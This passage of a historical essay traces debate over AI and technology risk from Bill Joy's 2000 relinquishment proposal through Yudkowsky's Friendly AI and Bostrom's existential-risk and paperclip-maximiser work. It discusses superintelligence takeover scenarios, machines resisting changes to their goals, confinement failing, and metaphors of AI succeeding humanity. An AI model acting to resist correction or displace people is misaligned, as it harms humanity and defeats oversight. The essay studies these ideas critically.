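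In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international agency control nuclear weapons work. The plan failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the arms race followed. Joy concluded from this that scientists must act before the technology exists. He thought the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists discuss arms control, had started about fifteen years too late, in 1957.

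Joy conceded that nuclear technology in 1945 had been easier to control than the new technologies, because its civilian and military uses were fairly easy to separate and instruments could detect tests and radioactivity. Governments still failed to agree on controls, which makes his history less encouraging than he wanted it to be. He thought the situation in 2000 was better in one respect, because nobody faced an enemy like Hitler. People were pursuing the new technologies out of habit, desire, commercial competition and curiosity, and could in principle choose to stop.

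Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper profile, that others compared Joy's article to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb was possible. The precedent is awkward because Einstein's letter helped start the American bomb project.

### Relinquishment

Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger before he made his proposal. Some people suggested leaving Earth, but he asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, and he expected the danger to follow the emigrants. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body.

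The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, which meant restricting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. The United States had realised that these weapons were hard to invent but easy for others to copy, so it was safer not to invent them. Treaties banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. Joy hoped that governments would make a habit of giving up dangerous technologies and would also cut the world's nuclear weapons to about a hundred.

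He knew that somebody would have to check. His means of verification were:

- inspections like those that arms controllers had worked on for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings
- new protection for intellectual property, so that companies could open their work to inspectors without losing their secrets
- a code of conduct for scientists and engineers, similar to the Hippocratic oath
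- whistleblowers willing to report violations at high personal cost

Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. A deeper difficulty is that the biological weapons treaty bans weapons but not biological research, while Joy wanted to limit knowledge that companies could use for good or ill. The treaty also has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons in secret after signing it. It shows that a powerful country may give up a class of weapon when it thinks doing so is in its own interest, but not that all countries can be made to keep such a promise.

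Joy never listed the research he thought should stop. He continued to work on making software more reliable, which he believed made the world safer. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop this work if he came to believe the opposite, and that he could now imagine that happening.

### The symposium at Stanford

Joy had to defend his position almost at once, at a free public symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, who had been uneasy about intelligent machines since Deep Blue, organized it. The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded to a mailing list as *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, said that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books were "not the works of crackpots", although their scenarios were often shocking. The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor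 of genetic algorithms. An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), put the audience at 700 to 800.

According to the same report, Hofstadter said he had stacked the panel with people open to the idea of something like sentience in machines, because he didn't want another debate about whether computers could be conscious. This left time for other questions, but it also meant that the panel's views were not a measure of expert opinion. Joy was the only speaker who wanted research to stop.

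Moravec answered Joy directly in the organism.earth transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He compared the new technologies to dynamite, which anybody can learn to make and some people misuse. Society has developed ways to limit the damage, he said, much as animals evolved immune systems. He expected that if someone released an engineered disease, it might do considerable damage, but the world would then mobilise a thousand times as many people to fight it as had created it.

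This argument assumes that enough people survive the first attack to organise a defence. It also works much better for diseases than for robots. Defenders would outnumber and outthink a terrorist with a germ, but Moravec himself forecast that robots would be more intelligent than people.

Moravec then used Joy's own argument against his proposal. He said the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero" because they need no special materials and people can develop them on a small scale. Like Vinge, he also thought that competition would keep the research going. His point about materials adds to Vinge's argument, because the features that make a technology easier to misuse also make it harder to ban.

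Joy argued in his article that ideas can't be taken back once they are out, so people must act before the discoveries are made. But that would require somebody to forbid research before anyone knows what it will find. Moravec's argument also applies less strongly to robots if they need large computers and a great deal of money, as they probably did in 2000.

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, gave three more reasons against relinquishment, which Craig Kaplan recorded in unofficial notes for Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). Merkle argued that without research people don't understand what they are talking about, that bad actors will get the technology anyway, and that technology saves lives. He also suggested asking whether a technology mainly helps attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles do. Joy asked him which side nanotechnology mainly helps. Kaplan, who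 plainly liked Joy, thought Merkle avoided answering. It was a fair question, because Merkle's second reason is persuasive only if having the technology helps people defend themselves against it.

Holland doubted the timetable. He said that the effectiveness of software was not doubling anywhere near every eighteen months, and that a lizard solves harder problems than a chess player. He also thought that regulatory bodies and open discussion could manage the dangers, as they had after the Manhattan Project, as long as people avoided mistakes they could not recover from. Joy would have agreed with that condition, but he doubted that anyone could guarantee it while the research went on.

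Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, adopted Moravec's image of robots as "mind children". He wanted to train them to be good citizens and then let them go their own way, and he expected humans to become freer without being replaced. John Koza presented results from genetic programming, in which a computer varies and selects programs until one solves a problem. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a figure between Moravec's and Kurzweil's. His programs had begun to match human performance on certain problems when they used as many operations as a brain performs in one to three seconds. These results were more tangible than anything else presented that afternoon, but success on selected problems doesn't show that such a program could replace a person.

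Late in the day Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy announced that he would stop developing all software and hardware in case it harmed the world. The audience laughed. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything without restraint was probably naive and that some caution was wise. Drexler had founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology, and Merkle belonged to it. The institute praised the meeting in *Controversial spiritual robots debate now online* as "the best debate on machine intelligence seen in academia in years".

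### How much to give up

In October, Kurzweil (2000) gave a more considered reply in *Promise and Peril*. He accepted most of Joy's warning but disagreed with him about what to do. He said that he often found himself defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible.

Kurzweil first objected that a broad ban would forfeit enormous benefits. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers had cancelled every bioengineered treatment because somebody might misuse the methods. He also thought a ban on nanotechnology unworkable, because there is no single project to stop. Engineers in every field are making things smaller, which leads to nanotechnology. A ban, he argued, would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

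Kurzweil argued that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. He quoted Kaczynski, who had written that medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. Kaczynski had concluded that all technology must be given up. Kurzweil agreed that the parts are closely connected but thought that technology does more good than harm.

Joy had not asked for the end of medicine, so the argument about cancer patients answers a wider ban than he proposed. But he invited it by not specifying which research should be given up. Kurzweil was more specific. He supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a nanomachine must get the instructions for copying itself from a secure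 central server, so the copying stops if the server stops sending them.

These are more practical than anything in Joy's article, but they don't help with the third of his technologies. A rule against replication in the wild doesn't cover a superintelligent program that runs on ordinary computers, and a machine that can outthink its designers might obtain the instructions without permission. Kurzweil, who expected such machines by 2029, proposed no equivalent limit on research into them.

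He took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. People feared at first that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but defences had kept the damage to much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing. He argued that people would respond far more intensely to something that could kill. Averages like this are reassuring about harms that happen often and can be repaired, but Joy was worried about a single event that might leave nobody to improve the defences.

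### What societies do to technologies

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that both the optimists and Joy overlooked the role of people. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused both of "tunnel vision", meaning that they predicted a technology's future without noticing the governments, courts, customers and protesters who would change its course.

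Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist predicted that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Cost and technical trouble contributed to the shortfall, but so did accidents, protest, regulation and treaties. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers in Europe and farmers in India turned against them. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer reply, added the case of StarLink, a modified corn. A company had earned less than $1 million by licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated crops.

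These cases count against Kurzweil and Moravec at least as much as against Joy. If protesters and regulators can drastically slow nuclear power, then people can restrain a profitable technology, and relinquishment is less hopeless than its critics claimed. Brown and Duguid wanted new institutions to restrain technology and thought Joy relied too much on the consciences of individual scientists. But Joy had also asked for treaties and inspections, so they disagreed with him less than the titles of their replies suggest.

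Joy could still object that society often responds after a disaster. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn people against nuclear power, and neither accident threatened humanity. Social forces can also promote dangerous technology. Governments built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons for political rather than technical reasons. A forecast that includes society has to include rivalry between states and companies as well as consumer boycotts.

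Brown and Duguid were more dismissive of the threat from robots. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. Robots would not threaten society, they argued, until they could "survive a committee meeting", join a union or pass a law. They added that roboticists at a 2000 MIT conference had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

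The description of machines was accurate for 2000, but Joy's date was thirty years away. Brown and Duguid assumed that the standstill would continue, despite their own warning against assuming that a path will continue. Zero is also a strange answer to a question about "eventually", since it requires certainty about every future century. Still, the vote shows that most roboticists thought little of the forecasts Joy had accepted.

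Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerating a threat can itself do harm. Thomas Malthus had calculated that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger than in his day, while food production would have grown only ninefold. Population grew sixfold, and food kept pace. In the meantime, his argument had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. Brown and Duguid feared that an alarmed public might similarly give up civil liberties, which is a reasonable worry about a plan that needs inspectors in every laboratory and on every network.

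### Gray goo and its designers

Nanotechnology researchers had thought about gray goo for years. Toth-Fejel wrote that Drexler's book had left him depressed for months about the end of civilisation. He recovered when he and others found that such self-copying machines would be very hard to design. Von Neumann had described a self-copying machine about half a century earlier, and nobody had yet built one. A version that could survive in the wild would be even harder to build. Toth-Fejel also thought that anyone able to design one could easily prevent it from mutating, so that it could not evolve beyond its designer's intentions.

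Merkle made a similar point, which Brown and Duguid adopted. An artificial replicator needs a carefully controlled environment, with the right materials and energy, and cannot survive outside it. Living things took hundreds of millions of years of evolution to become as adaptable as they are. Joy's "simple laboratory accident" is therefore improbable, since it would require researchers who can barely build a fragile replicator to accidentally build one hardy enough to survive in the wild.

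The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because someone who wanted to destroy the biosphere would try to make the machine hardy and would leave out Toth-Fejel's protection against mutation. It also doesn't apply to genetics, where the replicators already exist and evolution has made them hardy. Someone designing a plague would only need to alter a living organism. Joy's case against genetics therefore held up better under technical criticism than his case against the other two technologies, though genetics had the least to do with the forecasts by Kurzweil and Moravec that had first alarmed him.

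### The response

Joy complained in his article that people who knew about the dangers seemed "strangely silent", and that when he pressed them they told him the dangers were nothing new. The article was widely discussed in the months that followed. Newspapers commissioned replies while the issue was still new, including one by the science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer, who recalled in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015) that it appeared in Toronto's *Globe and Mail* on 16 March. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted in July that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy. When *Wired* printed a selection of letters that month, in *Rants & Raves* (2000), its editors described an "overwhelming outpouring of intelligence and energy".

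*Wired* had reason to speak well of its readers' letters, but some of the people Joy most wanted to reach were less impressed. Dixon's list of news stories included one from *Wired*'s own online service headlined "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'". Joy carried on, and by October he was writing or speaking about the subject at least once a week. He had also asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take it up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences.

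## From mailing lists to research, 1996 to 2003

Joy and his critics argued mostly about whether anyone could stop the research. By then a few subscribers to the Extropians mailing list were asking what goals a superintelligence would have and who would choose them. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, made these questions a research subject between 1996 and 2003. Both had begun by asking how soon superintelligence would arrive, as Vinge and Moravec had.

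### The Extropians

The Extropians were technology optimists, and many hoped to benefit personally from the changes that Moravec and Vinge described. In *FAQ*, an entry he posted to the list that August, Bostrom (1998) wrote that transhumanists, as such people called themselves, tend to want to become superintelligences. They hoped to do this by uploading, or by gradually improving their brains with drugs, wearable computers and implants. People with that ambition have less reason to worry that superintelligence will replace humanity, and more reason to ask when it will arrive.

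List members also tested ideas before those ideas reached a journal. During the 1998 debate about Vinge's Singularity, Damien Sullivan argued in a post that superhuman intelligence already existed (Finney et al.). No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, he wrote, but a company can build one, and its chief executive makes decisions based on more work than any one person could do.

Bostrom left companies out of his definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) because he did not count them as intellects. A company also does worse than a single person in many fields, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The stricter definition is more useful for thinking about danger, because a company consists of people, who have human motives and can refuse orders, and a machine might have neither of these limits.

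### As fast as possible

On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky told the list that he had published an essay, "Staring Into The Singularity". In his announcement, *Sites* (1996), he described the essay as an attempt to show that minds smarter than ours would be utterly incomprehensible and that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

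These claims are hard to reconcile, because nobody can know that it is good to create such minds quickly without knowing what they will do. Yudkowsky needed another premise. Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) identified it in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, telling the list that he had been sure "the Powers will be ethical". The Powers were superhuman minds, and he had assumed that if they were ethical, he would survive and become one of them.

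The belief that great intelligence brings goodness combines two ideas. One is that some things really are right, and that a more intelligent mind will be better at discovering them, just as it would be better at physics. The other is that a mind that knows what is right will do it. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, since people often do what they know to be wrong.

In September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", because efficiency might require it. He said that his commitment hardly depended on the odds, even if they were anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent. He argued that every earlier generation had died and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". Some generation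 would have to face the choice eventually, so he saw no point in putting it off.

This is close to Moravec's view of robots as humanity's children, and it depends on the word "greater". If superhuman minds are bound to be ethical, they will at least do something worthwhile with humanity's atoms, but if they might pursue any goal at all, humanity could die and leave nothing of value behind. The argument against delay also assumes that people can't affect the outcome. If they can, delay is worthwhile because it gives them time to improve their chances.

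Yudkowsky dropped the premise itself within the next three years. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) still explained how to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution for that purpose. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and within a year it had published a nearly book-length document on how to make an AI benevolent.

### The machine's goals as a design problem

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He wrote that the differences between human and machine psychology are "subject to our design decisions". If so, a machine's intelligence alone doesn't make it good or bad, because that depends on choices its designers make, deliberately or not.

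Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such methods might work for a while but would fail completely as the AI improved. He also wanted designers to assume that nobody could constrain the AI by force. He called this assumption "conservative", since a design that is safe without confinement is also safe with it. He therefore agreed with Vinge that confinement was unreliable. Vinge had also rejected built-in rules, whereas Yudkowsky thought that safety had to come from the machine's goals.

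Yudkowsky illustrated friendly behaviour with an imagined planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A perfectly friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side causes fewer accidents, even if its programmers had guessed wrong. Moravec's plan to write corporate law into robot companies required people to anticipate each situation. Yudkowsky's approach tries to avoid this by having the programmers supply the aim and leaving the machine to find out the facts.

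The example is easy because the two factions share an aim. Facts alone can't settle a dispute between people who want different things. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't think of an interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in these terms. His short summary of friendliness included eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Many people would accept that list but disagree about what counts as coercion.

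Yudkowsky also considered a sceptic who asks whether an AI told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might convert the whole solar system into computing equipment and exterminate humanity along the way. He replied that the story alarms people only because they can all tell that this behaviour is unfriendly, and that if an AI fully understood whatever lets people make that judgement, there might be no need to compromise.

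A machine could know exactly why people object to being turned into computing equipment and still do it, because knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. The designers must therefore make the machine's goals depend on its understanding of people. Much of the document is about this connection. Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, a later summary, describes the document's subject as the design of goal systems rather than the content of the goals.

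Yudkowsky also rejected the proud and resentful machines in Warwick's book. He argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, so a designed mind need not have it. He called the idea of an AI staging a human-style political rebellion an "absurdity". In his chapter on policy, he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

Ben Goertzel and Eric Drexler both praised the document, but nobody could test its proposals because no AI in 2001 made broad plans in the real world. The institute published the document itself, so it did not have to satisfy a journal's referees.

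### Bostrom's forecast

In 1998 Bostrom was at the London School of Economics. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* set out a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. Previous forecasters had mostly used a single figure for the brain's computing power, but Bostrom used a range. For the lower end he took Moravec's estimate from the retina, 10¹⁴ operations per second. For the upper end he counted the signals between neurons:

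10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. That speed would have to double about six times to reach the lower figure and about seventeen times to reach the upper one, which is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ before rounding. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every twelve to eighteen months, so the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines this fast.

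Bostrom hoped that engineers could create the software by copying the way the brain learns. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the same tissue can learn such different jobs, the brain may rely on a few general learning rules rather than a separate inherited design for every skill. Bostrom thought that neuroscientists might know enough about these rules in fifteen years, which he called "a wild guess". The experiments are decent evidence that the rules are few, but they don't show how long it will take to find them.

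Bostrom wrote little about danger in the paper. He called it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that superintelligences would stay obedient, or at least harmless, but he expected people to build superintelligence with such a guarantee, and probably without one. One reason he gave was that some people did not think it would necessarily be bad for machines to gradually displace biological humans. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant to present only one side of the case, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

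Bostrom was already writing in 1998, in an FAQ entry for the Extropians, that the "big question" was how to make superintelligence benefit humans instead of harming them. He thought that economists, philosophers, military strategists and even science fiction writers would have to help answer it. Unlike Yudkowsky, he didn't have to abandon an earlier belief that superintelligence would be ethical, but he had little to say at the time about how to answer the question.

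### Leslie and the study of extinction

John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) was the main philosophical work on human extinction in the 1990s. Leslie surveyed many possible causes and asked whether extinction would be bad, a question Moravec had answered by saying that humanity's children would carry on. The book also defended Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which Joy later mentioned in his notes.

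A made-up example shows how strong the argument would be if it were sound. Suppose only two futures are possible, a short one in which 100 billion people ever live and a long one in which 100 trillion do. You first give the short future a 5 per cent chance, then learn that you are among the first 100 billion people. That is true of everybody in the short future but of only one person in a thousand in the long one. If you treat yourself as a random member of the human race, the chance of the short future rises to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 98 per cent.

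Bostrom admired Leslie's book but didn't rely on this argument. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he said that the reasoning might be sound in theory, but that our actual situation did not meet some of its conditions. The paper began as a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering. In a note with the draft, posted by the institute as *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that it might become a white paper for the institute, but it appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* instead.

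The paper classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning they would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this definition sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and ranks catastrophes that cause mass suffering lower. Bostrom had said that endurable disasters could still be extremely serious, but a ranking affects which problems people work on.

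This definition puts more weight on the value of what survives than on whether the survivors are human, so machines could replace humanity without it automatically being a disaster. If Moravec's robots were the worthy heirs he expected, intelligent life from Earth would continue and might flourish. A permanent halt to technology, however, would count as an existential disaster even if everybody lived comfortably.

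Bostrom listed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the possible sudden extinctions, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the chance that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. His example closely resembles Yudkowsky's. People tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The programmers have mistakenly made a subgoal the machine's highest goal. The example is not strictly an extinction of intelligent life from Earth, because the machine is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. Bostrom evidently counted it as one because nothing worth having survives.

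In another scenario, the small group that makes the first superintelligence controls it and chooses its goals, and the future reflects only that group's values. This resembles Kaczynski's fear of a tiny elite, except that the elite needs to choose only once.

Bostrom also included the unrestricted competition that Moravec had expected among machines in space. Minds that put all their resources into growing and reproducing would outcompete those that used some for play or anything else people value, and the less competitive minds might disappear. Moravec saw this as the next stage of evolution, but Bostrom thought it could destroy everything that makes the future worth having. He thought only a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, could prevent this loss.

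He thought it would be "misguided" to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He said this figure was subjective, and it covers every cause, so it isn't an estimate of the danger from AI. He thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate people in a conventional war, the kind of threat he associated with Warwick. He suggested that people may overrate such wars because they make good stories.

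### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known example comes from his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal.

The example answers Whitby and Oliver's complaint that people who predicted a takeover never gave the machines a motive. The machine kills people because they are in the way or are made of useful material, so it needs no ambition, resentment or instinct for survival. It would do the same if its goal were to make staples. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could want only to serve humanity and have no wish to be free.

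Bostrom accepted half of a belief Yudkowsky had once held. If ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, he wrote, a superintelligence could do it better than humans. But its designers would choose its original motives, and a machine built to make paperclips would not necessarily act on what it learned about ethics.

He also argued that a superintelligence would keep the goal it started with:

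1. The machine judges every option by how well it serves its present top goal.
2. Changing that goal is one of the options.
3. If it adopted a different goal, it would probably do less for the present one.
4. So it will not deliberately make the change.

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would not deliberately change its top goal gives some reassurance only if the machine starts out friendly, because a mistake in the first version becomes permanent. De Garis had feared that a machine that redesigned itself would gradually lose its sympathy for people. Bostrom's argument does not rule out accidental changes, and it applies only to a mind with a clear top goal. He noted that humans may not have one, and took this as a reason to build superintelligences that do.

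Bostrom didn't expect anyone to write out a complete description of what people want, because the designers could ask the superintelligence to work out what they intended. But a machine will do this honestly only if it already cares about their intentions. Good's proviso had the same difficulty, since it required a machine docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

Bostrom's position on speed was surprisingly close to Yudkowsky's 1996 slogan. He recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first. This is a good reason to want superintelligence before nanotechnology, but a weaker reason to hurry, because researchers who still don't know how to choose a safe goal might use extra years to find out.

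### What they owed to the popular books

Yudkowsky wrote in the same 1998 message that he had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about people with plans of this kind, and had dreamed of uploading himself and building his own planet. Then he borrowed a collection of Vinge's stories from the library and read a sentence about history reaching "a kind of singularity". He decided that Vinge was right, and his next thought was, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

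Later accounts put more emphasis on Good. On his website, Yudkowsky says the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", and he starts from Good's intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, also begins with Good and presents Vinge and Kurzweil as later authors who used another name for the same idea. These accounts describe the logic fairly, but Yudkowsky's 1998 message is better evidence of how he came to the subject, because he wrote it only a few years after reading Vinge.

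Bostrom's citations show a more limited influence from earlier writers. In both papers he cited Moravec and Kurzweil to support the claim that superintelligence might be possible fairly soon, and in 2003 he cited Vinge to support the claim that it might arrive suddenly. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's work when he discussed badly chosen goals. He also thanked Leslie for comments and Joy for discussions, and noted that the controversy over Joy's article had drawn attention to some of the risks. But he thought a complete ban on a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, and preferred to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people.

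The popular books were therefore the source of the forecast, and they led Yudkowsky to his vocation, but they contributed much less to the account of what could go wrong. Moravec had, however, proposed simple modules that would determine a robot company's goals, and long before him Good had written that machines should have the aim of serving people. Both men treated the choice of goals as one precaution among several. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected every other precaution to fail against a superintelligence, so they thought safety depended on getting its goals right.

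## What the metaphors of succession assume

Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked what goals a superintelligent machine would have. The popular books of the 1990s had mostly dealt with that question by comparing machines to something familiar and assuming the same outcome would follow. If robots are our children, they will presumably resemble us and treat us kindly, whereas a superior species will presumably wipe us out. Such comparisons are hard to avoid when nobody has seen a superintelligent machine, but these outcomes depend on facts about children or species that may not be true of machines.

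| Image | Who used it | What it makes seem natural | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and heirs | Moravec, Minsky, Kelly | Pride, and a willing handover | Machines inherit our values, and parents should welcome being surpassed |
| The next species | Moravec, Joy, de Garis | Replacement as a law of nature | Whatever survives is superior, and nobody chooses the result |
| Pets and farm animals | Butler, Warwick, Vinge, Kaczynski | Captivity, kind or cruel | Machines will want from us what we want from animals |
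| Slaves and gods | Moravec, Warwick, Vinge, de Garis | Obedience, revolt or worship | One side must be master, and great power brings wisdom |
| Retirement | Moravec | A long rest at others' expense | The others will keep paying, and humanity's work is done |

Most of these writers used several images at once. In his 1993 article, Moravec calls the first household robots "literal-minded slaves". By about 2050, he writes, their descendants will steer people as adults steer toddlers, and in the abstract he looks forward to a "worthy successor". These comparisons make humans slave owners first, then retirees, and finally small children. A reader who accepts each comparison in turn could easily miss the point at which the owners lose control.

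People expect slaves to revolt because a slave has wishes that the owner suppresses. Moravec saw that a robot might be different. Enslaving a person takes force and constant vigilance, he wrote, but engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role. He pointed to worker castes among insects and to self-sacrificing mothers as natural examples. Both are poor precedents for devotion to another species, because worker ants and mothers make sacrifices for their own relatives, which evolution favoured because relatives share genes. Vinge's "benevolent gods" raise the opposite problem, since believers usually credit a god with goodness and wisdom as well as power. The forecasts of computing power supported at most the claim of power.

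Moravec chose the image of retirement deliberately. He wrote that people could receive the robots' taxes under any name, but "calling it a pension is meaningful symbolism". A pension is money that retired people have earned and somebody has a duty to pay. However, the workers who pay for pensions have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and robots would have neither reason to support the system. Moravec himself thought actual retirement communities "too sleepy to be a good model", because their residents have finished their life's work and are in declining health. He preferred Kuwait and Switzerland, and predicted that Western democracies would come to resemble "lazier Switzerlands". But the Swiss govern themselves, so their example can't show how people would live under the care of something more intelligent.

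### Children and heirs

Minsky ended his article by saying that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died during evolution, and that our job is to see that their work doesn't "end up in meaningless waste". This gives people a duty to leave heirs and makes refusing to build them look like ingratitude. But the heirs would fulfil that duty only if they kept whatever made the work worthwhile, and machines that cared about none of it would themselves be the waste he was warning against.

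Human children resemble their parents mainly because they are born with brains that evolution fitted for life among other people, and then spend many years depending on adults who teach them. A machine has neither unless somebody provides a substitute. Minsky partly recognised this when he asked who should decide the mind-children's attributes, since nobody would need to decide on traits the children were bound to inherit.

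Moravec came closest to giving a reason for inheritance when he described the Exes, his name for former humans and abandoned company divisions living in space. He expected each of them to divide its mind into a detailed design it would change often and a "constitution" of general principles it would hardly ever change. Former companies would keep much of the corporate law that people had written into them. He expected former humans to stay decent because he saw no reason for them to do otherwise, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?"

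Moravec then undoes much of this by supposing that the constitutions would evolve. Exes would occasionally alter them, by accident or after long study, and the more effective versions would spread by Darwinian selection. "Effective" here can only mean good at helping the owner survive and multiply. Kindness to humans would gradually disappear unless it happened to help with that. Moravec called the constitutions "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world", but a moral code that changes as DNA does can end up very different from the original.

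The claim has somewhat better support now than it had in 1993. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they take in far more of human culture than a robot that learned to clean kitchens would have. Machines will therefore probably know what people value. They need that knowledge to inherit human values, but it isn't enough, since a fraudster also knows what his victims value.

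The metaphor also assumes that parents should be glad when their children surpass them. Most parents are, partly out of love and partly because they lose nothing by the child's success. A woman who becomes a better doctor than her father doesn't take away his house, and if she did, few people would tell him to be proud of her. Parental feeling is therefore a reason to welcome machines that surpass us, but not machines that replace us. Moravec told Platt that a new generation doesn't make the old one extinct. That is true of human generations because the old would die anyway and the young wait for them to do so, but machines that wanted the space would not need to wait.

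Parents also choose to have a child, whereas a few companies and governments would decide to build humanity's heirs on behalf of billions of people, who may already have children and expect them to inherit the world. Joy rejected the comparison to parenthood. He thought that if people moved their minds into machines, the result would probably not be human in any sense we understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

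### The next species

Writers who call machines the next species make succession look like something that happens to people. Joy quotes the historian George Dyson, who sided with nature but added that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines". Moravec stated a general rule, "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors", and supported it with a single episode in the history of South American mammals.

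In the passage Joy reprints, northern placental mammals eliminate almost all the southern marsupials, including pouched equivalents of tigers, within a few thousand years of the Isthmus of Panama rising. Palaeontologists have since studied this exchange in much more detail, and their findings don't support most of this account.

Placental mammals have lived in South America for as long as marsupials have. The placental group that includes armadillos, sloths and anteaters has been there for about 65 million years. Rodents had arrived by about 41 million years ago and monkeys by about 29 million, according to *The latitudinal diversity gradient in South American mammals revisited*, which still counts marsupials among the continent's main groups of living mammals.

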